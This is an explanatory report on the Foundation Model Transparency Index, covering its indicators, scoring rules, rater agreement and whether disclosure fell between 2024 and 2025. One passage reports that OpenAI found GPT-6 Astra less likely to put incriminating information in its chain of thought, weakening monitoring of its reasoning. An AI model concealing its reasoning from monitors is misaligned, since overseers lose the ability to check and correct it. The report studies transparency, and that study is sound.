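# What transparency indices for frontier AI models measure, and what they omit

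## What is a transparency index for AI developers?

A transparency index scores companies on how much they tell the public about what they do. Researchers write a list of questions, look for each company's public answers and turn them into a score. For companies that build large AI models, the main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has published three times since October 2023. Its questions cover the data and computing power behind a model, the tests its maker ran, the rules for its users and its effects after release. A company that discloses a lot can score highly even if its model is unsafe or the company behaves badly.

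### What outsiders can learn about one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, so there is an official answer to the question of what OpenAI trained Astra on.

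OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These are the form's highest ranges, and they have no upper limit. OpenAI named one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It filled the space for the most relevant domain names it had crawled with categories, including legal and government resources and "region-specific portals". It acknowledged obtaining private datasets from third parties but listed none. When asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticked "other" instead of yes or no.

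Some of OpenAI's answers are specific. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives the period of collection as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. It also names three of its own earlier models that wrote synthetic training data, and tells ChatGPT users that their conversations may have been used in training, depending on their settings. An outsider can therefore tell what sorts of material went into Astra, but not whether a particular newspaper, forum or book did.

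OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much longer and reports many tests of the model's resistance to misuse, its behaviour towards teenagers and its skill at finding security flaws. But it describes the training data in only one sentence, mainly as "diverse datasets".

According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, a company that buys an AI tool often cannot find out what kind of content the model learned from or how the supplier monitors for problems after release. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts needs to know where those contracts end up. A researcher who tests Astra on exam questions needs to know whether the same questions were in its training data, because a good mark may then reflect memory rather than skill.

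Rishi Bommasani, one of the founders of the index, argued in its launch announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2023), that without transparency regulators "can't even pose the right questions". A photographer whose pictures are on a file-sharing site cannot tell from the category "document-hosting and sharing services" whether OpenAI copied them. A lot of money can depend on the answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

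These readers do not all want the same information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) observe in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a model's results on standard tests may help a researcher or customer but mean little to an investor or policymaker, and they do not expect any single report to serve everyone. A list of questions meant to cover all these needs gets long, and the Stanford team's has 100.

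### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. EU legislators call it a "general-purpose AI model". Building one takes immense amounts of data and computation, but using one takes much less. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the index, gives this difference as the reason a few companies build the prominent models and thousands of others depend on them.

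The index scores the developer, the company that builds and releases the model. Most developers offer several models, so the researchers pick one flagship for each, based on the resources spent on it, its capability and its social impact. In the December 2025 edition, the flagships included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), where the index is based. Astra came out nine months later, so that edition doesn't cover it.

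A disclosure is any information that a developer makes available to the public, whether or not anyone has checked it. On 22 September 2026, for example, OpenAI revised the results of a set of health-related tests in Astra's system card because it had run the tests with a faulty configuration. The original results had been public for nearly three weeks, and they counted as a disclosure despite the error.

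An indicator is one yes-or-no question in an index, with a written standard for earning the point. Wan and colleagues give each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Under "Crawling", for instance, they ask for the crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. Under "Public datasets", they ask for the five largest public sources by volume. OpenAI's summary for Astra includes the crawling information: the crawler is GPTBot, and sites can block it with a standard file called robots.txt. The summary appears to fall short on public datasets because it names only one of a possible five, though only the index team could say how it would mark the answer. The indicators fall into three domains: upstream (what goes into a model), model (the model itself and its release) and downstream (its use and effects).

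A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published at release. A model card is a shorter version. In both, the developer decides what to include. OpenAI could describe its safety tests at length and its training data in one sentence because no one else had specified what the document should cover.

A transparency report gives information on each indicator in an index, so people outside the company decide what it covers. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls this "independent specification" and includes it among six principles for such reports. The other five are that a report should put everything in one place, follow a clear structure, give the context a reader needs, use the same format for every company and explain how the company calculated its figures. For the December 2025 edition of the index,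 seven developers wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six from public information.

### Transparency, openness and interpretability

In an index of this kind transparency means information about a model. Two neighbouring ideas often go by the same name.

Openness is public access to the model itself, or at least to its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone download the weights of its model R1. Someone with the weights can run and modify R1 without knowing which websites DeepSeek collected its data from. Disclosing information about how a model was made is transparency, as when OpenAI names the crawler that collected Astra's training data.

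Openness and transparency tend to go together, but only loosely. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models disclosed more on average than developers of closed ones, but they rated three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, as relatively opaque. Writer, which sells to businesses and which they do not list as an open developer, was among the three companies that disclosed the most. Releasing a model's weights satisfies one of the index's 100 indicators.

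Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, such as which parts of the network led it to reject one job application and pass another. Some researchers also call this transparency, but Bommasani and colleagues expressly exclude that sense in the founding paper. The two senses are distinct because a developer could publish everything it knew about a model and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

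OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information there, and concludes that developers also need other ways to examine models. This disclosure is rather good transparency because it tells the public about a weakness in the company's own oversight, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

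### Where the idea comes from, and what an index adds

Social scientists have long used composite indices, which combine many small measurements into one score for something too broad to measure directly. The United Nations ranks countries this way in its Human Development Index. AI transparency indices have a closer precedent in the internet industry.

In 2010 Google began to publish how often governments asked it to remove content or hand over information. Its first report covered more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. Other companies followed, especially after Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance in 2013, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published similar reports (Bommasani et al., 2024). The reports were hard to compare because each company chose what to count and how.

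Campaigners responded by scoring the companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, graded them in a series called "Who Has Your Back", and Ranking Digital Rights produced a Corporate Accountability Index. The scores put some pressure on the firms, and some, including Apple and WordPress, advertised their good results. But new voluntary reporting by the major platforms declined steeply after 2021, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its transparency pages.

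Bommasani, Klyman and their colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton brought this practice to foundation models in October 2023, when they scored ten developers. They feared that AI companies would repeat the secrecy of social media, and they had a fresh example to hand, because OpenAI had just declined to reveal the size of GPT-4, the hardware behind it or how the company had built its dataset. A second edition followed in May 2024 and a third in December 2025; in mid-October 2026 Exame was still reporting on the third as the latest. (Stanford's separate *AI Index* has a confusingly similar name. It tracks broad trends in the field and does not score companies.)

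A transparency index mainly adds comparison to the system cards and summaries that developers already publish. System cards are hard to compare with anything else. OpenAI warns readers of Astra's card against direct comparison even with scores in its own earlier cards, because its tests and grading methods keep changing. An index applies the same questions to every developer, which makes missing answers easier to see. Someone who reads only OpenAI's documents may never notice that they lack, say, a figure for the water used in training, but will see the gap in a row of 13 companies under the heading "water usage".

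Repeating an index also lets readers compare a developer's disclosures over time. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model and reported energy use of between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed neither in 2025. A reader could not have learned of this change from the company's 2025 documents alone. Comparisons over time work best for single items like these, because the team rewrote many of its questions for the third edition, so total scores from different years are no longer based on the same list.

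To combine 100 answers into one number, researchers must decide which questions to include and how much weight to give each. Bommasani and colleagues concede in the founding paper that the result can be reductive and overly subjective.

### Index, standard, law and audit

People often confuse a transparency index with a reporting standard, a disclosure law or an audit. The internet industry has had all four, so it is a convenient example of how they differ.

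Ranking Digital Rights produces an index, which scores companies from outside. A company that scores badly suffers only in reputation. A reporting standard has no scores and instead sets out what a company should write. The think tank New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published one for online platforms, the Transparency Reporting Toolkit, and Twitter rebuilt its reports to follow it.

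A disclosure law makes publication compulsory. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a transparency report twice a year. These reports revealed facts that companies had little reason to volunteer. For example, X had more than 2,000 content moderators who worked primarily in English, and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch and several other languages.

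An audit checks whether the published information is true. The same Act also requires the largest platforms to publish audit reports. Without an audit or a similar check, outsiders have to trust a company's figures, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that social media companies have rarely given third parties enough access to validate them.

AI developers now have at least a draft reporting standard. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe the Disclosure Recommendations from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The recommendations would guide companies on what to include about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. Neither writer is neutral here, since Wallace works for the coalition and Allison-Hope has it as a client. As of late September 2026, the coalition was still collecting comments on the draft, and no company has to follow it.

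OpenAI published its training summary for Astra because a law requires it. The summary's printed boxes, with their fixed ranges and headings, serve as a reporting standard. The Stanford team could use the answers as evidence the next time it scores OpenAI for its transparency index. An auditor would need access to the training data to check whether Common Crawl is the only large public dataset in it, and OpenAI mentions no such check.

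## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index turn disclosures into a score?

The 2025 index scores each of 13 developers from 0 to 100, giving one point for every indicator on which the developer's public answer meets the written standard. The team began writing the questions in January 2025 and released the scores in December. Wan and colleagues published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

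### Writing the questions

The team drafted the 100 indicators between January and March 2025. Outside AI researchers then reviewed the draft, as did an advisory board of five academics and practitioners. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the board also advises on how to compute and present the scores. The indicators divide among the three domains as follows:

| Domain | Points | Topics, with the number of indicators on each | Example |
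|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Acquiring data (12), processing data (3), properties of the data (5), computing power (9), training methods (3), other resources (2) | How much energy did the final training run use? |
| Model | 30 | Basic information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), safeguards (5), release (8) | Which outside bodies tested the model before release? |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), rules for the model's behaviour (4), safeguards in products built on it (5), rules for users (5), accountability (3) | How often does the developer enforce its rules for users? |

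In earlier editions, developers sometimes earned points for useless answers. A company could describe its model's capabilities simply as "text generation". For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues required developers to list the capabilities they specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

### From a question to a 0 or a 1

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows how IBM's answers are scored. For each indicator, including simple ones such as data size, it prints the question, IBM's answer, the score, the scorers' reason, the notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer.

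One indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is whether the developer discloses the size of the data it used to build the model. Under the indicator's notes, the developer must give the size in suitable units, to at least one significant figure, and separately for text, images and other kinds of data. It should count only the data it trained on, not data it set aside for testing or collected but never used. In the sample answer, an imaginary company reports training on 3 trillion tokens of text, 1 million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

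IBM reported training Granite-3-8B on 12 trillion tokens. One figure was enough because Granite 3 handles only text. The scorers wrote that IBM had clearly disclosed the data size for specific models, and gave it the point. The notes for this indicator don't require companies to explain how they counted the tokens. IBM had earned the same point a year earlier by writing only "2.5 trillion tokens", according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). AI21 Labs gave a figure of 1.2 trillion in 2024 but none in 2025, so it scored 0 that year.

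OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which lists the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, is harder to score. The index team deliberately aligned its data questions with the categories of the EU form that OpenAI filled in. But the index requires a figure to one significant digit, and a range with no upper limit doesn't provide one, so on a strict reading OpenAI would get no point.

The standard is much more demanding for train-test overlap, the share of a test's questions that were already in the model's training data. The developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured the overlap. In the sample answer, the imaginary company reports 1.6% for a coding test and 4% for an information-retrieval test. IBM, which had published results on 12 tests, replied that it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models but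 would do so for Granite 4 in a report later that summer. The scorers gave it 0, and none of the other 12 developers earned this point either.

### Rules for difficult answers

Few answers are as clean as a number of tokens, and several rules determine what happens to the rest.

Many of the questions, including those on public datasets and on products that use the model, cover only the five largest items. In earlier editions the team asked about every data source and often got nothing, so after talking to companies it limited the question to the largest ones. It is also lenient about how developers rank them. IBM earned the point for public datasets by naming two large collections of web text, its own crawl, and two collections of computer code. Even a perfect answer to this question would not tell a photographer that their pictures were in a developer's sixth-largest source.

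The rule on reproducible evaluation is stricter. Earlier editions didn't make clear what a developer had to show to support a claim that outsiders could repeat its tests. Now it must point to public code and prompts, under an open-source licence, that let others reproduce all the results it reports. The code doesn't have to be what the developer ran. IBM earned the point for its capability tests by explaining that they were all public and that anyone could rerun them with common tools such as lm-eval, a free testing program. For its risk tests, it linked to the prompts and a short piece of code. A developer that publishes only a table of results doesn't earn the point, even if its tests were good.

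A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing all the requested information. A company that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much electricity they used, but it can still earn the point for energy if it states what it doesn't know and why, and names the company that does know. The same rule applies to carbon emissions and water. A contract can also excuse a developer from disclosing. When the team asked how IBM paid its suppliers of licensed data, IBM got the full point for replying that it paid three of them a licence fee and that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, prohibited disclosure.

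This rule can make a score easy to misread. IBM and Writer, which sell models to other businesses, explained that they lack key information from those customers about how much people use the models and for what. Writer received all five points for usage data, although Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of usage. A reader who saw only the five points might well assume that Writer had published such statistics.

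A developer can also earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. IBM earned three points by saying that it had acquired no new data from human workers, because the team asks separately about the sources of such data, the instructions to the workers, and their pay and protections. It earned two more by saying that it does not train on its customers' prompts. This is reasonable, since the public learns what it wanted to know in both cases, but it means that a single piece of information can earn several points.

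The exact wording of an exception can determine whether a developer gets a point. The team asked IBM how risky its model was before and after the company's safeguards, and then whether outsiders could reproduce those tests. IBM gave the same answer to both questions, word for word. It said it doesn't measure risk before applying the safeguards because the model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions and can't sensibly take the tests. The scorers gave this answer 1 on the first question, where they make an exception for a developer that "does not mitigate risk in this way". They gave it 0 on the second because the exception there covers only a developer that does not mitigate risk at all.

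IBM's score of 1 looks generous. Two questions earlier, IBM had said that it reduces risks through supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), but it had not measured the effect. Wan and colleagues still list IBM among only three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work, even though IBM got the point for explaining why it has no such evaluation.

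### Choosing the developers

In late April 2025, the team wrote to 23 companies. It left out universities and non-profits, whose practices differ from those of businesses, and companies that had not released a foundation model that year. It also tried to cover different regions and different kinds of companies and models.

Seven companies agreed to write a report. The index team then added six that it considered too important to leave out: Anthropic and xAI for having some of the most advanced models, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image models and Mistral for Europe. Anthropic was included despite refusing to take part, whereas Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined and have no score. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

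Each of the seven companies chose its flagship model, as of May 2025, in consultation with the index team. A company's disclosures can also cover models other than its flagship. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3, an update from April 2025, but IBM's figures for computing power, energy and water are for an earlier version, Granite 3.0 8B. Its answer on data size also includes two Granite 4 models. The scorers accepted all of these disclosures.

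### Collecting the answers

The seven companies had four weeks to answer the 100 questions and could ask for up to two more weeks. They could include previously unpublished information, which became public when the team released the reports. For the first time, the team gave them a sample answer to every question, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format.

To write the other six reports, the team searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. They used only what the companies had published, because a newspaper story might be wrong and the company might never have confirmed it. A member who speaks Chinese did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek. The team could not find information that a company had never made public, which is one reason its reports scored about half as much on average as those the companies wrote.

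Looking for 100 pieces of information on each of six companies took the team weeks, so it also tried out an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out searches by itself, built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The team gave the agent each indicator's definition, notes and sample answer. The agent could make up to ten web searches per indicator, limited to sites such as the company's own, and open any PDF it found, since developers often put technical details in long documents. It then returned its evidence, a list of missing information and a suggested score. The team used the evidence but decided every published score itself.

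Team members then compared the two searches, indicator by indicator, and recorded whether the people or the agent had found more relevant information, or whether they had found much the same. These are the averages per company:

| Domain | Indicators on which people found more | Indicators on which the agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
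| All 100 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The agent did better than the people for five of the six companies and tied with them on Alibaba, where each found more than the other on 16 indicators. For Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agent, the agent found more on 13 indicators and the people on 9. Wan and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects where companies publish information. Training details tend to be in a few technical documents that need close reading, which people did better. Information about use and policies is scattered over many pages, and the agent was good at finding it.

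Both the agent and the people overlooked information, but the agent also returned passages that only seemed relevant, which the people mostly didn't do. Its long answers left more room for these false positives. Often only an expert could tell whether a passage answered the question, and the team checked every item by hand. Wan and colleagues see potential for agents to cut the cost of this work dramatically. They may be right, but they don't report how many false positives there were or how long the team spent removing them, so it is hard to know how much time the agent saved. The people who judged the agent's results against the human ones also belonged to the team that had done the human search.

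### Two scorers and 1,300 decisions

With 13 developers and 100 indicators, the team had 1,300 decisions to make. Two members scored each one independently. They agreed on 1,162, or 89.4%, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions. They discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus and wrote down their reason.

Some of the 89.4% agreement would have occurred by chance. Most of the scores were 0, and two people who each give mostly zeros will often agree even if they never read the answers.

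By a rough calculation, the two scorers would have agreed on about 57% of their decisions even if they had awarded points at random. The final average score was 40.69, and developers gained 9.71 points on average after the first scoring, so the scorers must have awarded about 31% of the points at first. If each had given points to a random 31% of the indicators, both would have given a 1 about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31) and both a 0 about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69).

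The two scorers agreed about 32 percentage points more often than chance would predict, out of a possible improvement of about 43. Dividing the first number by the second gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is an approximation and does not come from Wan and colleagues. It assumes that both scorers were equally generous, and it relies on an average gain that includes a few changes the team made for consistency. An exact figure would require each scorer's original marks.

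This level of agreement is enough to separate a very open developer from a very closed one, but small differences in score are less reliable. The scorers disagreed on an average of nearly 11 indicators per developer, while Google and Amazon finished just two points apart, at 41 and 39. If the team had settled a couple of those disagreements differently, the two companies could have changed places.

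Many of the decisions were also easy. Amazon stated that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google said the same for 30, so the scorers had little to disagree about on those. They probably disagreed more often on answers that required judgement. Both scorers came from the team, so their agreement is evidence that team members apply the standards consistently. An outsider with only the published notes might well score some answers differently, such as IBM's on the effect of its safeguards.

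### The developers respond

In August 2025 the team began sending all the developers, including the six that had not written a report, their scores and the reasons for them. Companies had a week to give a first response, and many then had long email exchanges with the team or arranged video calls.

On average, developers clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, or about one point for every two answers revisited. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66.

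Nearly a quarter of the average final score came from this stage. Some of the increase presumably corrected the scorers' mistakes, for example when a company pointed to a document they had missed. Some came from companies that explained themselves better or disclosed something new. The average gain combines all of these, so it doesn't measure how much more the public learned. But the published reports include the replies, so anyone can read what persuaded the scorers.

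This stage favours companies that are willing to spend time on it. Anthropic, for example, did not write a report, but its staff discussed the team's version at length with the team. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort companies make. Two equally secretive developers could score several points apart because only one of them replied to the team.

The team then finalized the scores and sent the finished reports to the companies for a last check. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that all the scores were final by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

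### Adding up the points

The final score is the sum of the points for each indicator. The team gives every indicator the same weight, so a figure for water use counts as much as a figure for train-test overlap. The number of indicators on a topic therefore determines how much that topic counts toward the score. A developer can earn up to 12 points for disclosing how it acquired its data, but only four for what it discloses about its model's capabilities.

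IBM, for example, scored 95, the highest score in the history of the index. It earned all 34 upstream points, 28 of the 30 model points and 33 of the 36 downstream points. It lost one model point for train-test overlap and another because outsiders could not reproduce tests of its safeguards. It lost one downstream point each on usage data, impact and rules for users.

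## What do the scores show, and did transparency really fall?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. About two thirds of that drop comes from a change in which companies the index covered. The nine companies scored in both years lost 6 points on average, but the index's team also rewrote most of the questions between the two years. Some of the nine did stop publishing information they used to publish, so part of the decline is real, but the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much transparency fell.

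### The scores

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
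| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – | Index team |
| Average of all developers scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 | |

The first edition scored 10 developers, the second 14 and the third 13, and each average in the last row covers all the developers scored in that edition. Wan and colleagues report several of the earlier scores only as changes, so some figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from reported changes. For example, AI21 Labs' 2024 score of 75 is its 2023 score of 25 plus the 50-point rise that *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the second edition, reports.

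The preprint by Wan and colleagues gives Anthropic a score of 46 in some places and 43 in another, and gives Meta both 31 and 28. The higher scores must be right, because no other combination produces the paper's average of 40.69. They also fit the marks on individual indicators. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI earned two that Anthropic missed, which puts Anthropic 11 points above OpenAI's 35, at 46.

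IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs score far higher than everyone else. Without IBM, the average would be 36, and OpenAI, the median developer, scores 35. A typical developer therefore satisfactorily answers about a third of the questions. Midjourney and xAI share the second-lowest score in the index's history, above only Amazon's 12 in 2023.

Similar totals can come from different disclosures. Google and Amazon scored two points apart, but they got different marks on 18 of the 100 indicators. Google earned the point on ten of those and Amazon on the other eight.

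### What developers disclose most and least

Developers disclose the most about how people may use a model and the least about what went into building it. The middle column of the table below gives the share of available points that all 13 developers together earned on each subject. The last column gives the share without IBM and Writer, calculated from the same scores.

| Subject | All 13 developers | Without IBM and Writer |
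|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 5% |
| Usage data | 25% | 13% |
| Computing power | 26% | 12% |
| Impact | 29% | 18% |
| Acquiring data | 31% | 22% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 34% |
| Release | 69% | 65% |
| Rules for users | 69% | 67% |
| Safeguards in products built on the model | 75% | 71% |

IBM and Writer supplied much of what the public learned about the least transparent subjects. On computing power, for example, the other 11 developers together earned 12 of a possible 99 points for disclosure. Seven of those were for naming the provider of the computers, which for large companies such as Google and Alibaba only meant saying they had used their own.

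Ten of the 13 developers gave no figures on the environmental effects of training. Meta, one of the three that gave figures, put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and at zero by a second method that counts its purchases of clean electricity.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost. IBM estimated about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer's figure was $7–8 million, mostly for computing. Readers can't infer much from these sums about the cost of OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models that used the most computing power, by outside estimates, disclose the least about it.

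Six developers, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Anthropic scored three of the five points on usage data, behind only Writer and IBM. It had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with its Claude models.

All 13 developers state which uses they permit and prohibit, and publish terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Most companies need documents like these anyway, to protect themselves in court or to keep customers informed.

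Developers scored poorly in similar areas in the earlier editions. In 2023 they earned 17% of the points on computing power and 11% on impact, and in 2024 the team again found little information about training data, the people who produce it and the effects of models after release. The pattern has held despite a new list of questions and a different set of companies, so it is better supported than any comparison of total scores between years.

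### Comparing groups of developers

With only 13 developers, one company can create or remove a difference between groups. IBM's 95 raises the average of any group that includes it, so the table also gives each group's median, or middle score. All figures come from the individual scores above.

| Groups (number of developers) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (5) / closed (8) | 50 / 35 | 32 / 37 |
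| Mainly business customers (4) / others (9) | 68 / 29 | 69 / 31 |
| Frontier Model Forum members (5) / others (8) | 38 / 42 | 39 / 29 |
| Based in the US (9) / elsewhere (4) | 43 / 36 | 39 / 29 |
| Signed the EU code of practice (8) / did not (5) | 45 / 34 | 40 / 31 |
| Established firms (6) / start-ups (7) | 41 / 40 | 35 / 35 |
| Wrote their own report (7) / team wrote it (6) | 54 / 25 | 41 / 22 |

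Developers that release their models' weights score 15 points higher on average than those that don't, but their median is lower. The higher average is due entirely to IBM and AI21 Labs, since the other three open developers average 30. The 2023 edition gave better evidence of a link between open weights and high scores, because all three of its open developers finished in the top four.

The gap between developers that sell mainly to businesses and the rest is much larger, and it holds for the median too. Wan and colleagues classed a company as consumer-focused if it had a mobile app on Google's store but no programming interface of its own, business-focused if it had the interface but no app, and hybrid if it had both. They suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. That is plausible, but a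 group of four companies can't really test it, and Amazon, which is in the business group, scored lower than Google, a hybrid.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that works on AI safety. Its five scored members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all received scores between 31 and 46, while the other developers' scores ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the members coordinate their disclosures. They think large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

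Two other differences, between American firms and the rest and between established firms and start-ups, look weaker on inspection. Without IBM, the American average falls to 36.5, a point above the average elsewhere. Wan and colleagues, who all work in the United States, also acknowledge that some of their questions may assume Western practices. They report averages of 46.4 for established firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but their individual scores give averages of 41.0 and 40.4, which are nearly the same.

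The EU code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its signatories score an average of 11 points higher than the other companies, counting xAI as a signatory although it signed only part of the code. The code took effect in August 2025, after the companies had prepared their reports, and Wan and colleagues don't believe it affected the scores.

### Who writes the report

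Company-written reports score 54 on average and team-written ones 25, which complicates the other comparisons. For example, all four business-focused developers wrote their own reports, which may explain part of their lead. They still lead when compared only with the other companies that wrote their own, averaging 68 against 36 for Google, OpenAI and Meta, but that comparison covers only seven companies.

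The gap has two likely causes. A company that writes its own report can release information that nobody outside could have found. On about 20 of the 34 upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Companies willing to answer 100 questions are also probably more open in the first place.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two reasons by looking at six indicators for which the evidence is necessarily public, such as open weights and a log of changes. A searcher should find this evidence whether or not the company helps. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the rest averaged 3.5, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.2 on the whole index. Both reasons seem to matter, but six indicators are too few to show how much each contributes.

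The questions stayed the same between the first edition in October 2023 and the second in May 2024, but in the second the companies wrote the reports instead of the team. The team scored three companies for the same model both times. OpenAI gained 1 point for GPT-4, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and AI21 Labs gained 50 for Jurassic-2. AI21 Labs' score rose because the company had begun to answer the questions. Much of what it disclosed was new to the public, so the gain was real, but the size of the gain also shows that a low score is hard to interpret when a company hasn't written a report.

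### Where the 17 points went

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition, and the press has since repeated the claim that transparency is declining. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cited the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 (40.69 before truncation) as evidence that overall disclosure had declined. Exame reported the same fall but advised caution because the criteria had changed. The change in which companies were scored probably calls for more caution than the change in criteria.

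The 14 developers scored in 2024 averaged 57.9. Five of them are missing from the 2025 edition: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the group behind the StarCoder model. These five averaged 62.6 in 2024 and included two of the three highest scorers. Without them, the 2024 average falls to 55.3, a drop of 2.6 points that is unrelated to what any developer disclosed in 2025.

The nine developers that remain averaged 49.2 in 2025, 6.1 points lower than their previous average. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, and including them lowers the 2025 average by 8.5 points to 40.7. So about 11 points of the 17-point drop in the overall average come from companies leaving and joining.

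The 2024 average of 58 also covered only companies that had agreed to write a report. The team approached 19 companies, and the five that did not agree received no score. One of those five was xAI, which the team scored anyway in 2025 and gave 14. If the team had scored all five in 2024, the average would very likely have been lower.

Here are some fairer comparisons:

| Developers compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
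|---|---|---|---|
| All developers scored each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The same nine without IBM | 54.3 | 43.5 | −10.8 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The same seven without IBM | 54.7 | 47.3 | −7.3 |

The average score hardly changed for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, but IBM's 31-point rise offset a lot of losses elsewhere. Five of the seven scored lower, and the median change was a 6-point fall, the same as for all nine companies.

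Mistral's score fell 37 points, the largest drop and the hardest to interpret. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, an open model, to Medium 3, a closed one. Its upstream score fell from 15 to 0, and some of that drop may be due to missing information that Mistral would have supplied if it had written its own report again.

Scores fell at seven of the nine companies, but this isn't clear evidence of a trend, because at least seven would fall about 9% of the time even if each score were as likely to rise as to fall. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each fell by 6 points or less. The two scorers initially disagreed on nearly 11 indicators per developer, so changes of that size could easily come from small differences of judgement. The falls at OpenAI, Meta and Mistral are too large to explain this way.

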